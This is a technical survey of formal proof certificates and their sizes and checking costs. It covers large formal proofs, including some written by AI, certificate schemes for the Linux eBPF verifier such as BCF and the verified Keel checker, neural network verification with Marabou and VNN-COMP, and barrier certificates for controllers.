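Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, shows that the length of a proof's source can be a poor guide to its checking time. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger fraction of space than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales and colleagues completed the formal proof in 2014, mostly in HOL Light. It depends on hundreds of inequalities about distances and angles, and checking those took about 5,000 processor-hours, roughly 9,000 times what the official Lean kernel takes to check Mathlib.

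To confirm such an inequality, a program divides the possible values into small boxes and calculates a bound that holds throughout each box. If the bound is too loose to prove the inequality, the program divides the box further. HOL Light's kernel can't run this program directly, so it has to process every addition and multiplication as a chain of logical steps. Gonthier avoided this for the four-color theorem by having Coq's kernel run a verified program.

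Hales and colleagues proved the inequalities in many separate HOL Light sessions and a classification of certain graphs in Isabelle. Their final theorem, in HOL Light, is that the Kepler conjecture follows if the inequalities and the classification hold. A reader therefore also has to trust that the statements proved in the other sessions match these two assumptions.

### Proof lines per line of code

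In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the C code of seL4, an operating system kernel, does what its specification says. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine code. Xavier Leroy reported 42,000 lines of Coq in its development, of which 14% were the compiler itself, 10% defined what programs in the various languages mean, and 76% were the proof. There were about five lines of proof per line of compiler.

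The two ratios aren't directly comparable. Leroy wrote the compiler in Coq's own language, where functions behave like mathematical functions. The seL4 code changes shared data through pointers, so its proof has to rule out unwanted changes at every step. A line of Coq can also do more than a line of C.

Proving more about the same code raises the ratio. The talk *Proof Engineering* (Klein, Matichuk and colleagues, 2015) reports that the seL4 proofs had grown to 500,000 lines in 500 files, and by then also covered confidentiality, integrity and the compiled machine code. If the C code was still around 9,000 lines, this was about 55 lines of proof per line of code. The original proof about the C code assumed that several things were correct, including the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code.

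Klein and colleagues found that the specification of an seL4 function predicted the length of its C code well. In a related study from the same year, several members of the group found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the length of its statement, including the definitions the statement depends on. At that rate, doubling that length would make the proof about four times as long.

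These figures count lines of source, but a receiver needs to know the size of the terms or the time to check them. Even the people who wrote the proofs lost time waiting for Isabelle. One of Klein's colleagues estimated having spent weeks waiting over the years, and was willing to give up soundness temporarily for faster feedback.

### Proofs written by AI

In August 2026 Claude wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. This took 11 days. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of Lean in the proof, of which about 2.5 million lines are generated boilerplate. These figures exclude Mathlib, which the proof also uses.

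DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the platform for the project, notes that the proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib. It is also almost 90 times as long as the odd-order proof. Fermat's Last Theorem needs much more mathematics, so the difference doesn't measure how wordy Claude is. But the proof has about 18 supporting lemmas for each theorem, and those lemmas are local to their files, so two files that need the same fact may both have to prove it. This fits Aryal's finding that AI-written proofs achieve less of the possible saving from shared pieces than Mathlib does.

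If the proof exported and checked at the same rate as Mathlib, the export would take up about 30 GB, and the official kernel would take almost three hours to check it. Verifying it from source reportedly took 15 hours and 230 GB of memory, which is more memory than most personal computers have. Anthropic says most of the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

Another large AI-written proof is much quicker to check. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and formalized its results in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports. The Arena has a test named "navier-stokes-euler", which appears to be this proof. It is 1.5 GB, and the official kernel checks it in 11.2 minutes with 2.5 GB of memory. Nano-lean needs about 16 seconds. This is about 7.5 minutes per gigabyte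 for the official kernel, somewhat more than Mathlib's 5.7. (Lean4Lean wrongly rejects the proof.)

### Shortening proofs automatically

AI systems can also shorten existing proofs. In 2025 researchers at Meta trained a language model, ProofOptimizer, to shorten Lean proofs written by other AI systems, and used Lean to confirm that each shorter version was still valid. The model reduced proof length by 87% on a set of school competition problems, 57% on harder university competition problems, and 49% on one system's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The shorter proofs also tended to check faster.

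Length and checking time don't always fall together, because one short command can start a long search. An example from Mathlib shows how large the difference can be. Mathlib has a type with only three values, −1, 0 and 1, and one has to prove that multiplication on it is associative. The original proof split this into all 27 combinations of three values:

```
original:     cases a <;> cases b <;> cases c <;> rfl
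replacement:  decide
```

The definition containing this and similar proofs took about 35 seconds to compile. When Kyle Miller used `decide`, which settles such claims by computation, elaboration took less than half a second. The case splits had been slow because Lean's compiler at the time was also processing the proofs unnecessarily. The kernel was not the bottleneck, so an exported version of the original proof might have been quick to check.

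Lean Refactor Arena's *Contributing* describes a benchmark that measures both the length of a proof and the work Lean does to compile it. It counts length in tokens, so removing line breaks doesn't help. The proofs collected so far have 55 to 209 lines. Each theorem must exist unchanged in several versions of Lean, because a shorter proof might work only in the version it was optimized for.

### Checking a library once

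When a new proof uses a library theorem, the kernel looks up its statement in a table of accepted results and doesn't recheck the theorem's proof. Checking a new theorem therefore takes only the time needed to check its own proof term and expand any library definitions that the check requires.

Suppose a receiver checks Mathlib once with the official kernel, which takes 2,022 seconds, and then receives 1,000 certificates whose own terms take 0.1 seconds each to check. The total is 2,122 seconds, or about 2.1 seconds per certificate. Checking all of Mathlib again for every certificate would take more than 23 days.

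The receiver still has to load the library. In January 2024, Lean loaded all of Mathlib in 1.5 seconds. The compiled files were 3.1 GB, but Lean could use them directly from disk without rebuilding them in memory. A compression tool reduced them to 200 MB for downloading.

The same principle let many AI agents work on Fermat's Last Theorem at once. DAPLab's platform, Prove2Me, kept a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could prove one statement by assuming others that had not been proved yet, and other agents could work on those. The proof was complete only when no unproved statements remained.

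A self-contained exported certificate loses part of this advantage because it includes everything its theorem depends on, including the parts of the library it uses, and the checker goes through all of it. The 11.2 minutes for "navier-stokes-euler" therefore include time spent checking some of Mathlib. Using a trusted copy of the library avoids rechecking it, but the receiver must make sure that nobody can alter the copy, and the supplier and receiver need exactly the same version.

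In a discussion started by Bailey (2024), Kim Morrison said Mathlib's maintainers were considering running a separate kernel check only on changes about to enter the library, not on every version contributors uploaded.

### Changes that force a new check

How much a receiver has to check again depends on what has changed:

- **A proof.** If someone replaces a theorem's proof but not its statement, the kernel has to check only the new proof. Results that use the theorem remain valid.
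- **A statement.** Every proof that uses the theorem needs a new check, and some may fail.
- **A definition.** Every theorem that depends on the definition needs a new check, even if its own text is the same.
- **The kernel.** The terms stay the same, but after a fix for a soundness bug, the receiver should check everything from untrusted sources again.

Changed definitions need the most care. Suppose a library defines a safe speed for a robot as less than 50 centimeters per second, and someone lowers this to 30. The theorem "the robot always moves at a safe speed" looks the same, but the old certificate only proves that the speed stays below 50. A receiver who accepts the theorem because the same sentence was accepted before, without checking which definitions it referred to, would let the robot move too fast.

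Build tools often repeat more work than necessary, since a simple tool rebuilds every file that depends directly or indirectly on a changed one. Lean's newer module system reduces this rebuilding by separating public from private information. Proofs are always private, so changing one doesn't affect other files. The contents of a definition are also private unless its author makes them public. Ullrich reports that 64% of Mathlib's data is private, and that the separation cuts the memory needed to import Mathlib by 48%.

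New versions of Lean can break source files that worked before, even if every theorem is still true, because the commands that search for proofs change between releases. Exported terms don't contain those commands, so they are less fragile, but they can still fail if a definition in the library changes. A supplier who expects a certificate to last for years therefore has a reason to keep the exported terms as well as the source.

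Rechecking a large library is often quick. The official kernel can recheck Mathlib in about half an hour after a bug fix, but rechecking Flyspeck's inequalities would take thousands of processor-hours unless someone found a faster method. Repairing proofs after a change to the program can take much more human work than rechecking either one. Klein and colleagues had to update their proofs to match new features and bug fixes in seL4, and one of them concluded that this maintenance never ends, although verification itself is fast.

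## Certificates for programs loaded into an operating system kernel

An operating system kernel has full access to a machine's memory, so one bad instruction in it can crash the machine or expose every user's data. Developers still want to run some application code there, because passing data between the kernel and an ordinary program takes time. A typical example is a packet filter, a short routine that checks whether each packet arriving from the network should go to an application.

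Necula and Lee (1996) tried proof-carrying code on four packet filters in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. They wrote the filters by hand in DEC Alpha assembly language. Their safety policy lets a filter read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. All branches must go forward, so every filter finishes.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | File (bytes) | Checking time (ms) | Memory for checking (KB) |
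|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

Each file contains the code, the proof and a table of the symbols that the proof uses. Necula and Lee say the proof is about three times the size of the code. Alpha instructions are four bytes long, so the proofs should range from about 100 to 560 bytes. The symbol table grows with the number of different proof rules, not with the length of the proof. This is one reason the file for the 47-instruction filter takes only 22 bytes per instruction, compared with 48 for the smallest filter.

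### Checking once instead of on every packet

The alternatives in 1996 checked filters while they ran. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF) interpreted each filter and tested every memory access, which made it about ten times slower than the certified filters. Software fault isolation inserts instructions that keep memory accesses inside a permitted block. The certified filters ran about 25% faster than filters with these instructions, even though fault isolation enforced a looser rule. It let a filter read a whole 2,048-byte block, however short the packet was. Necula and Lee also wrote the filters in Modula-3, a safe language whose compiler adds bounds checks. The compiler could not remove many of these checks because Modula-3 cannot express the fact that every packet has at least 64 bytes. The safety policy for certified filters includes this fact as an assumption, so a proof can use it.

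Checking the certificate takes much longer than starting a filter under any of the other methods, but it happens only once. The TCP filter takes 1.71 milliseconds to check, and its faster execution makes up for that time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3, and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The test data came from a network that carried about 1,000 packets per second, so even 28,000 packets would take only about 28 seconds to arrive.

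Necula and Lee also certified a routine that uses a loop to compute the checksum of a packet header. The routine has 39 instructions and ran twice as fast as the C version in the operating system kernel. The file was 1,610 bytes, and checking took 3.6 milliseconds. They had to write its loop invariant by hand.

Necula and Lee warned that proofs could grow exponentially for programs with many conditionals in a row. The verification condition covers each path separately, and 20 branches in a row give 1,048,576 paths. An invariant after each branch avoids this, because the supplier can then prove 40 short stretches of code separately. None of the filters had this problem, but Necula and Lee thought this might be because people avoid writing such programs by hand.

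### What the Linux verifier does

Linux now lets applications load programs in eBPF, a much extended successor to the Berkeley Packet Filter, for networking, monitoring and security. These programs have no certificates. The kernel's eBPF verifier analyzes each one to determine whether it is safe.

The verifier follows the possible paths through the program. For each register, it records the smallest and largest possible value and which bits are certain. This is fast but loses information, as in the following example from Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021), in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers*. Here `r2` can be any number, and the array has eight bytes:

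```
r1 = r2
if r1 >= 8, stop
array[r2] = 0
```

The program is safe because `r1` and `r2` are equal. The verifier used to reject it because, after the test, it narrowed the range of `r1` to 0–7 but left the range of `r2` unchanged. The developers fixed this by making the verifier track which registers are equal. Fixes of this kind add code, and by 2021 the verifier had about 10,000 lines.

More code in the verifier also means more mistakes that let it accept unsafe programs. Nelson and colleagues count ten published vulnerabilities in the verifier in 2021. In a vulnerability from 2018, the verifier cut a number to 32 bits after a shift instead of before it. It then computed an offset of 0 where the real offset was −2, and accepted a program that wrote outside its array.

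### ExoBPF

Nelson and colleagues proposed ExoBPF, in which an application could produce a proof by any method and the Linux kernel would only check it. They described the behavior of eBPF programs in Lean and defined a program as safe if its execution can never get stuck, much as Appel and colleagues had done for the Sparc.

One of the two proof generators uses reflection, with the verifier's analysis reimplemented in Lean and proved once to accept only safe programs. The certificate for a program consists of this general proof and a short proof that the analysis accepts the program. The other generator translates the program into a formula for a SAT solver and includes the solver's trace in the certificate. It can handle more programs, but its certificates are larger and take longer to check.

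For one example program, the general proof was 28 MB and the specific proof was 8 KB. A checker written in Rust took 7.5 seconds to check the general proof and 1.3 seconds to check the specific one. Nelson and colleagues noted that the Linux kernel could check the general proof once and cache the result. Even then, 1.3 seconds is more than 500 times as long as Necula and Lee needed for their slowest filter on a 1990s processor. The specific proof is small, so most of that time probably goes into running the analysis inside the proof checker.

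Nelson and colleagues called ExoBPF a work in progress. They listed three barriers to using it in Linux: unknown performance on real programs, the need to add a Lean proof checker to the kernel, and the work of maintaining proof generators written in Lean. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) report in *Keel* that the proofs were very large and that the project was disbanded.

### Asking for a proof only when the verifier is stuck

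The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), by Hao Sun and Zhendong Su, keeps the existing verifier and uses certificates only where its analysis is too imprecise. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, describes the process:

1. The verifier reaches a check that it can't confirm, such as whether a write stays inside a buffer.
2. It goes back along the current path to find the instructions that affect the values in question.
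3. It goes through those instructions again and records each calculation exactly, as a formula instead of a range.
4. It combines these into one formula, which says that the program takes this path and the check fails.
5. It pauses and sends the formula to an ordinary program outside the Linux kernel. There, the SMT solver cvc5 tries to prove that no values make the formula true.
6. A checker inside the Linux kernel checks the solver's proof. If the proof is valid, the verifier continues with the new information.

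Sun estimates that solvers of this kind contain more than 500,000 lines of code. The Linux kernel does not have to trust any of that code. The checker has about 5,000 lines. As in Necula's protocol, the kernel computes the formula itself.

A certificate lists its formulas as a shared graph, followed by the proof steps. Each step names one of 50 rules and the earlier steps it uses. The checker goes through the steps once, in order, and accepts if the last one is a contradiction. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 02/17] bpf*, also requires that every step except the last be used by a later one and that the certificate be smaller than 8 MiB.

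With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected (79%). The 512 programs come from a collection of 1,588 compiled files. Sun (2025) explains in *Re*, a reply on the Linux developers' mailing list, that some of these files were compiled from the same source code with different settings, so the 512 include only files that led the verifier through different analyses. Without this filtering the share is similar, since 1,226 of the 1,588 files (77%) load in Cai and colleagues' tests. The proofs in Sun's tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, which is about the most the checker allows, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. These figures cover only programs that the verifier had rejected, so they don't show how often an ordinary developer would need a certificate.

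Proof-Carrying BPF, which Cai and Nagarakatte presented in 2026, produces the same kind of certificate at compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier, finds the checks that will fail, and stores the proofs in the program file. The verifier then doesn't have to pause, and the machine that loads the program doesn't need a solver. But the compiler's copy has to produce the same formulas as the verifier on that machine, so certificates might stop working after a Linux kernel update.

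### Two stack traces in one buffer

Cai and colleagues give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two stack traces, which are records of the functions running at a given moment, one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The function `get_stack` takes a starting position and a maximum length, and returns the number of bytes it wrote or a negative error code:

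```
usize = get_stack(buffer, 800)
if usize < 0, stop
ksize = get_stack(buffer + usize, 800 - usize)
```

If the first trace takes up 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300 and can have at most 500 bytes, so it ends no later than byte 800. This limit is the same for any length of the first trace, because each byte it uses moves the start of the second trace one byte later and leaves one byte less for it.

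The verifier computes a separate range for each number. The starting position `usize` and the maximum length `800 - usize` are each between 0 and 800, so the verifier adds the two ranges and gets an end between 0 and 1,600. An end of 1,600 is impossible because the start and the length can't both be 800, but the ranges don't record how the length depends on the start, so the verifier rejects the program.

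With BCF, it instead produces a formula that says:

```
0 <= usize <= 800   and   end > 800

where   end   = start + (800 - usize)
        start = usize, extended to 64 bits, added to 0, and cut back to 32 bits
```

The certificate refutes this formula in 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes:

| Steps | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 800 < 800 is false |
| 1 | usize + (800 + −usize) = 800 |
| 2 | 800 − usize = 800 + −usize |
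| 3–22 | start = usize |
| 23–24 | end = 800 |
| 25–29 | end > 800 is false |
| 30–31 | According to the formula, end > 800 |
| 32 | Contradiction |

Step 1 restores the relation that the verifier lost. The checker confirms it by collecting the terms on the left, where `usize` and `−usize` cancel. Most of the proof, steps 3 to 22, handles conversions between 32 and 64 bits that a person would hardly notice. The proof never uses the range of 0 to 800 for `usize`, because the end is 800 whatever `usize` is.

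Some equally simple facts need longer proofs. In Sun's example, a program shifts an unknown 32-bit number right by 31 places, which leaves either 0 or −1, and then combines it with −134 by a bitwise AND. The result is either 0 or −134. The program takes one path only if the result is −136, so it can never take that path. The verifier can't rule out −136 because it treats each uncertain bit as independent of the others, and −136 has ones only in places where −134 also has them. The certificate has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes. Both certificates come to about 25 bytes per step.

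### Thirteen bugs in the checker

With BCF, a supplier who can trick the checker can get unsafe code into the Linux kernel. Sun had tested the checker on the whole collection of programs and proofs, and tools that look for memory errors had found none. Cai and colleagues then tried to prove a checker for the same format correct and found 13 bugs in Sun's version:

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
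| The checker accepts a step without checking it | 1 |
| A proof rule is wrong | 6 |
| A missing check lets a rule run on unsuitable input | 4 |
| Memory errors | 2 |

Some of the wrong rules hold for ordinary whole numbers but not for machine words, where a result that is too large wraps around. In 8-bit signed arithmetic, for example, 64 × 2 is −128. Cai and colleagues found one such rule when they couldn't prove it in Lean.

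The bug with unchecked steps affected many ordinary certificates. In the programs from BCF's own evaluation, the checker accepted 7.2% of proof steps without checking them, including one of the 33 steps in the stack-trace example. Those certificates were valid anyway, so tests with real proofs did not reveal the bug. Cai and colleagues confirmed that several of the bugs were serious by forging certificates that a Linux kernel with BCF's checker accepted.

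Most of the bugs are a side effect of keeping certificates short. Sun points out that a checker needs only two rules in theory, resolution and one that translates arithmetic into formulas about single bits. The other rules exist to make proofs smaller, and 12 of the 13 bugs involve them. A checker with only two rules would have been easier to get right but would have needed larger certificates.

### A verified replacement

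Cai and colleagues' own checker, Keel, accepts the same certificates and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. They first wrote it as a program in Lean and proved that the conclusion of each of the 50 rules follows from the formula being checked. So if the last step is a contradiction, no values can make the formula true.

This version can't run inside the Linux kernel because it needs Lean's runtime. Cai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version in a small subset of C, which they had defined in Lean, and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the first version does. They also proved that it never reads or writes outside its memory and frees everything it allocates. The proof covers every response the Linux kernel could give. A request for memory can fail at any time, for example, so the proof would fail for code that used the memory without checking that the request had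 succeeded.

The C code has about 6,600 lines. The proof that it matches the Lean version has 52,398 lines, and the proof of its time and memory limits has 12,863. Together, the proofs have about ten lines per line of C, less than half the ratio for the original seL4 proof. Cai and colleagues chose the design and the theorems. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the code and the proofs, and Lean checked every proof. The AI tools also compared BCF's code with the specification to look for bugs.

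Many proof rules are simple equations, such as "x > y is the same as y < x". Keel stores 164 of these in a table, and a single theorem shows that the checker is sound as long as every entry is true. To add an equation, a developer has to prove only that equation. Cai and colleagues added 13, which took a median of 35 lines each, and they didn't need to change the checker's program code.

Inside the Linux kernel, 98.6% of certificates take 12 to 13 microseconds to check with either Keel or BCF's checker. The rest have a median size of 5.4 KB and take a median of 55 microseconds with Keel and 110 with BCF's checker. The gap widens with size. In tests outside the kernel, Keel was 8.1 times faster on a 5.6 MB certificate.

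Keel is faster mainly because it stores every formula only once. Two formulas are then equal exactly when they have the same memory address, so the checker can compare them in one step. BCF's checker stores a new copy each time a rule builds a formula, and has to compare the copies piece by piece. Keel's peak memory use is slightly higher, at 13 KB for the median certificate compared with 10 KB for BCF's checker.

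Keel and BCF's checker led to the same decision on all 1,588 program files. Keel also accepted 16 valid certificates that BCF's checker rejects, and it rejected the forged certificates. It didn't crash, hang or leak memory on 64 million certificates that Cai and colleagues made by altering existing ones.

### Proved limits on time and memory

Even a sound checker that reads each step only once needs a limit on its work, because a single step can refer to a formula like the doubling example t(30). That formula is tiny as a shared graph but has more than two billion nodes when written out.

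Keel prevents this with two counters, one for work and one for memory. It sets both at the start, in proportion to the size of the input. The work counter operates like this:

```
work = a * (input size in bytes) + b

before any operation whose cost k depends on the input:
    if work < k, reject the certificate
    work = work - k
```

If a were 100, a 1,000-byte certificate would get about 100,000 units. Walking through the two billion nodes would use them up and end in a rejection.

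To turn this into a theorem, Cai and colleagues proved for each function that the code between two deductions takes at most a fixed number of steps. If the checker takes at most R steps for each unit deducted from `work`, the whole check takes at most R times the starting value of `work`, which is proportional to the size of the input. The memory limit works the same way. It applies to the total memory the checker allocates, without subtracting what it frees, so it also limits how much memory is in use at any moment.

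The counters make the proof much simpler. For example, Cai and colleagues did not have to show that the table Keel uses to look up formulas stays fast even if an attacker chooses the entries, because a slow lookup just uses up more of the budget.

No valid certificate in the tests ran out of budget. Removing the counters made the ten largest certificates only 2% faster to check. The theorem is stated in steps of a model of C, so the actual time still depends on the machine.

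### Why these certificates stay small

A BCF certificate only has to show that one check can't fail on one path. The formula in the stack-trace example contains a single unknown number, and it would be the same even if the rest of the program had thousands of instructions. The existing verifier does everything else, including following the paths, tracking pointers and making sure that the program ends. An ExoBPF certificate, by contrast, had to prove from a formal description of eBPF that the whole program was safe.

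The size of a BCF certificate therefore depends more on the arithmetic in the formula than on the length of the program. This is usually an advantage, but a short program can need a large certificate if its safety depends on complicated bitwise operations.

This approach requires a larger trusted base. An accepted certificate guarantees only that a certain formula has no solution, so the receiver has to trust the verifier to produce the right formula and do the rest of the analysis correctly. Keel's proofs don't cover these steps. BCF also makes the verifier longer, and its first set of patches changes about 1,400 lines of it. BCF lets more safe programs through, but it doesn't address bugs like the one from 2018.

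### Adoption in Linux

Linux had not adopted any of these designs by November 2026. Sun posted BCF in November 2025 as a request for comments, the first of four planned sets of patches, and proposed enabling it only for privileged users. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains the eBPF code, asked about the test programs but added that this was "not a review yet". A year later, Cai and colleagues still had to apply BCF's patches themselves to test Keel. Linux developers do use formal methods to test the verifier. Its automatic tests include Agni, a tool that translates the code that computes ranges into logical formulas and uses an SMT solver to check that the ranges are correct.

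Research on certificates for whole programs has also resumed. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype from the Technical University of Munich that divides the work as Necula and Lee's system did. A program outside the Linux kernel finds the loop invariants and the relations between values, and the certificate lists them. The checker only confirms them, using a small set of rules made for eBPF. For a loop that reads a packet, the certificate might give the relation between the loop counter, the current position and the end of the packet. The checker then confirms that this invariant holds and that it makes every read safe, without going through the loop repeatedly as the current verifier may have to.

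Fink reports that early results are promising for larger programs, but the prototype covers only part of eBPF. A central problem is the safety policy. Necula and Lee could state their policy for packet filters in a few lines, but a policy for eBPF has to describe every instruction and every Linux kernel function that a program may call. It would also have to change whenever Linux adds or changes such a function, and Fink lists this upkeep among the open research questions.

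## Certificates about neural networks and physical systems

A neural network is much easier to describe than eBPF, because it only multiplies, adds and applies a simple function at each unit. The usual function is ReLU, which passes on a positive input unchanged, in which case the unit is on, and otherwise outputs 0, in which case the unit is off. If we know which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, and contradictions between these have short proofs. But a unit can be on for some inputs to the network and off for others, so the proof may have to cover both cases.

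### A network with two units

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, explain their method with this network, which has inputs x1 and x2 and output y:

```
b1 = x1 - x2      f1 = b1 if b1 > 0, otherwise 0
b2 = -2*f1        f2 = b2 if b2 > 0, otherwise 0
y  = f2
```

The claim is that if x1 is between 2 and 3 and x2 is between −1 and 1, then y is never between 0.25 and 0.5. The verifier assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction in each of three cases:

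1. **Unit 1 is off.** Then b1 is at most 0. The first equation, multiplied by −1, says that −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0. But the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1.
2. **Unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off.** Then y = f2 = 0, but we assumed that y is at least 0.25.
3. **Both units are on.** Then f1 = b1, f2 = b2, and b2 is at least 0. The certificate gives a multiplier for each of the five equations:

```
-2  *  ( x1 - x2 - b1 = 0 )
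 1  *  ( -2*f1 - b2   = 0 )
 0  *  ( f2 - y       = 0 )
-2  *  ( b1 - f1      = 0 )
 0  *  ( b2 - f2      = 0 )

sum:     -2*x1 + 2*x2 - b2 = 0
```

The left side of the sum is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can't be 0. The list (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) is a Farkas vector. By Farkas' lemma, such a vector exists whenever linear equations and bounds contradict each other. SMT solvers use the same kind of multipliers for inequalities.

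The checker confirms that the tree covers both states of each unit it splits on. It checks each closed case by multiplying, adding and comparing numbers, and never has to search.

### How the size grows

A closed case needs at most one vector, and a vector has one coefficient per equation. The vectors for the closed cases therefore take up about this much space:

```
closed cases * equations * bytes per coefficient
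```

Splitting on a unit replaces one case with two. If every path through the tree splits on k units, the tree has 2ᵏ closed cases, and one more split on each path doubles the size of the certificate.

A common test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five outputs. With two equations per unit and one per output, a vector has 605 coefficients and takes up 4,840 bytes at eight bytes per coefficient. A tree with 20 splits on every path and one vector per leaf would take up 5.1 GB, and each additional split on every path would double that. Splitting on all 300 units would produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

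Verifiers avoid many splits by first looking for tighter bounds. In the two-unit network, f1 is never negative, so b2 = −2 × f1 is never positive. Unit 2 is therefore always off and y is always 0, which proves the claim without splitting into cases. Verifiers record facts like this as lemmas, each with its own vector. Tighter bounds don't always remove the need to split. As with SAT formulas, if a method produced short certificates for every true claim, NP would equal coNP.

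### Measured sizes and checking times

Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, and tested it on 180 questions about ACAS Xu. Marabou found that the property held in 113 of them. Producing the certificates increased its running time by an average of 5.7%, and checking them was usually considerably faster than answering the questions.

Memory was a bigger problem. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report tests in which Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 questions, even with 16 GB. They then reduced the number of lemmas by removing those that no later step used and by looking for steps that didn't need all of their lemmas. For example, if the left side of a sum is at most −2, and one lemma lowered that maximum by 1, then the maximum without the lemma is −1. This is still a contradiction,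 so the step doesn't need the lemma.

The table shows averages for four of their six test sets. The number of vectors includes those for lemmas.

| Networks | Units | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s |
| Safety functions for controllers | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 2.6 s |
| Image classifiers | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
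| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

Shortening the certificates would reduce the average size for ACAS Xu from about 1.5 GB to 256 MB, assuming each certificate stored every coefficient. It made the verifier 2% to 24% slower on these four sets. For the image classifiers, checking the original certificates took longer than the 1,278 seconds Marabou needed to find them, but checking the shortened ones took about a sixth of the solving time.

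Removing only unused lemmas kept all 180 ACAS Xu questions within 16 GB, although 29 then reached the five-hour time limit. Marabou proved 107 properties this way, up from 82. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks.

### Rounding errors

Verifiers use floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. In the 2022 tests, 77 of the 1.46 million closed cases failed the check. An SMT solver with exact arithmetic then took under 20 seconds to prove each of those cases impossible, so the answers were right and only the certificates were faulty.

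Rounding in the supplier's vector is often harmless, because the checker doesn't need one particular vector. If the first multiplier in the example were −1.99 instead of −2, the left side would still be at most −1.99. Rounding inside the checker is more dangerous because it could make a slightly positive sum look negative. Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement checker for Marabou's proof trees, written in a language that also lets its developers prove theorems about the checker.

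Even with a perfect checker, a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for a deployed network that rounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that whether an input very close to a property's boundary violates the property can depend on how the software carries out the calculation. The organizers of this annual competition therefore fixed the exact software version for judging counterexamples.

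### The largest networks

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties, which ranged from small changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. The number of parameters is a poor guide to the difficulty of a proof, because a small change to the image may not be able to switch most units on or off, and the tool doesn't have to split those units into separate on and off cases.

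Transformers, the type of network behind language models, were harder. The competition's two vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. In 123 of 200 problems, α,β-CROWN proved that changing each color value in an image by at most 1/255 doesn't change the classification. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved. It may have a better method for these networks, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so these problems are a weak test for false proofs.

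Certificates would help here, but the competition doesn't require them for proved properties. Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which researchers built in two months with Claude Code, gave no such answers and came second.

Some language models have about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers parts of a much smaller language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It proves bounds on how individual layers distribute their attention when their input changes slightly. This is a much narrower claim than one about what the model will write. Each sample takes about one second.

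A claim about every possible text is hard to verify whatever the model's size, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model, without examining its internals, may have to try them all. Examining the internals helps, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that tools for large networks usually give up completeness, meaning that their proofs are sound but they fail to prove some true claims.

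Stating what the texts should have in common is also hard. One set of problems in the competition uses sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence and several rewordings into points in a 30-dimensional space, and the verifier has to show that a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the smallest box containing them. The proof covers every point in the box, including many that correspond to no sentence, but not a new rewording that the language model places outside it.

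### Barrier certificates

A controller for a machine makes decisions repeatedly, so a proof about one decision is not enough. A barrier certificate covers any number of steps with a single function B, which assigns a number to each state of the system. It has to meet three conditions:

```
start:   B(x) <= 0 for every state x in which the system can start
unsafe:  B(x) > 0  for every unsafe state x
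step:    if B(x) <= 0, then B(next(x)) <= 0
```

The system starts in a state where B is at most 0, and no step can take it to a state where B is positive. It therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

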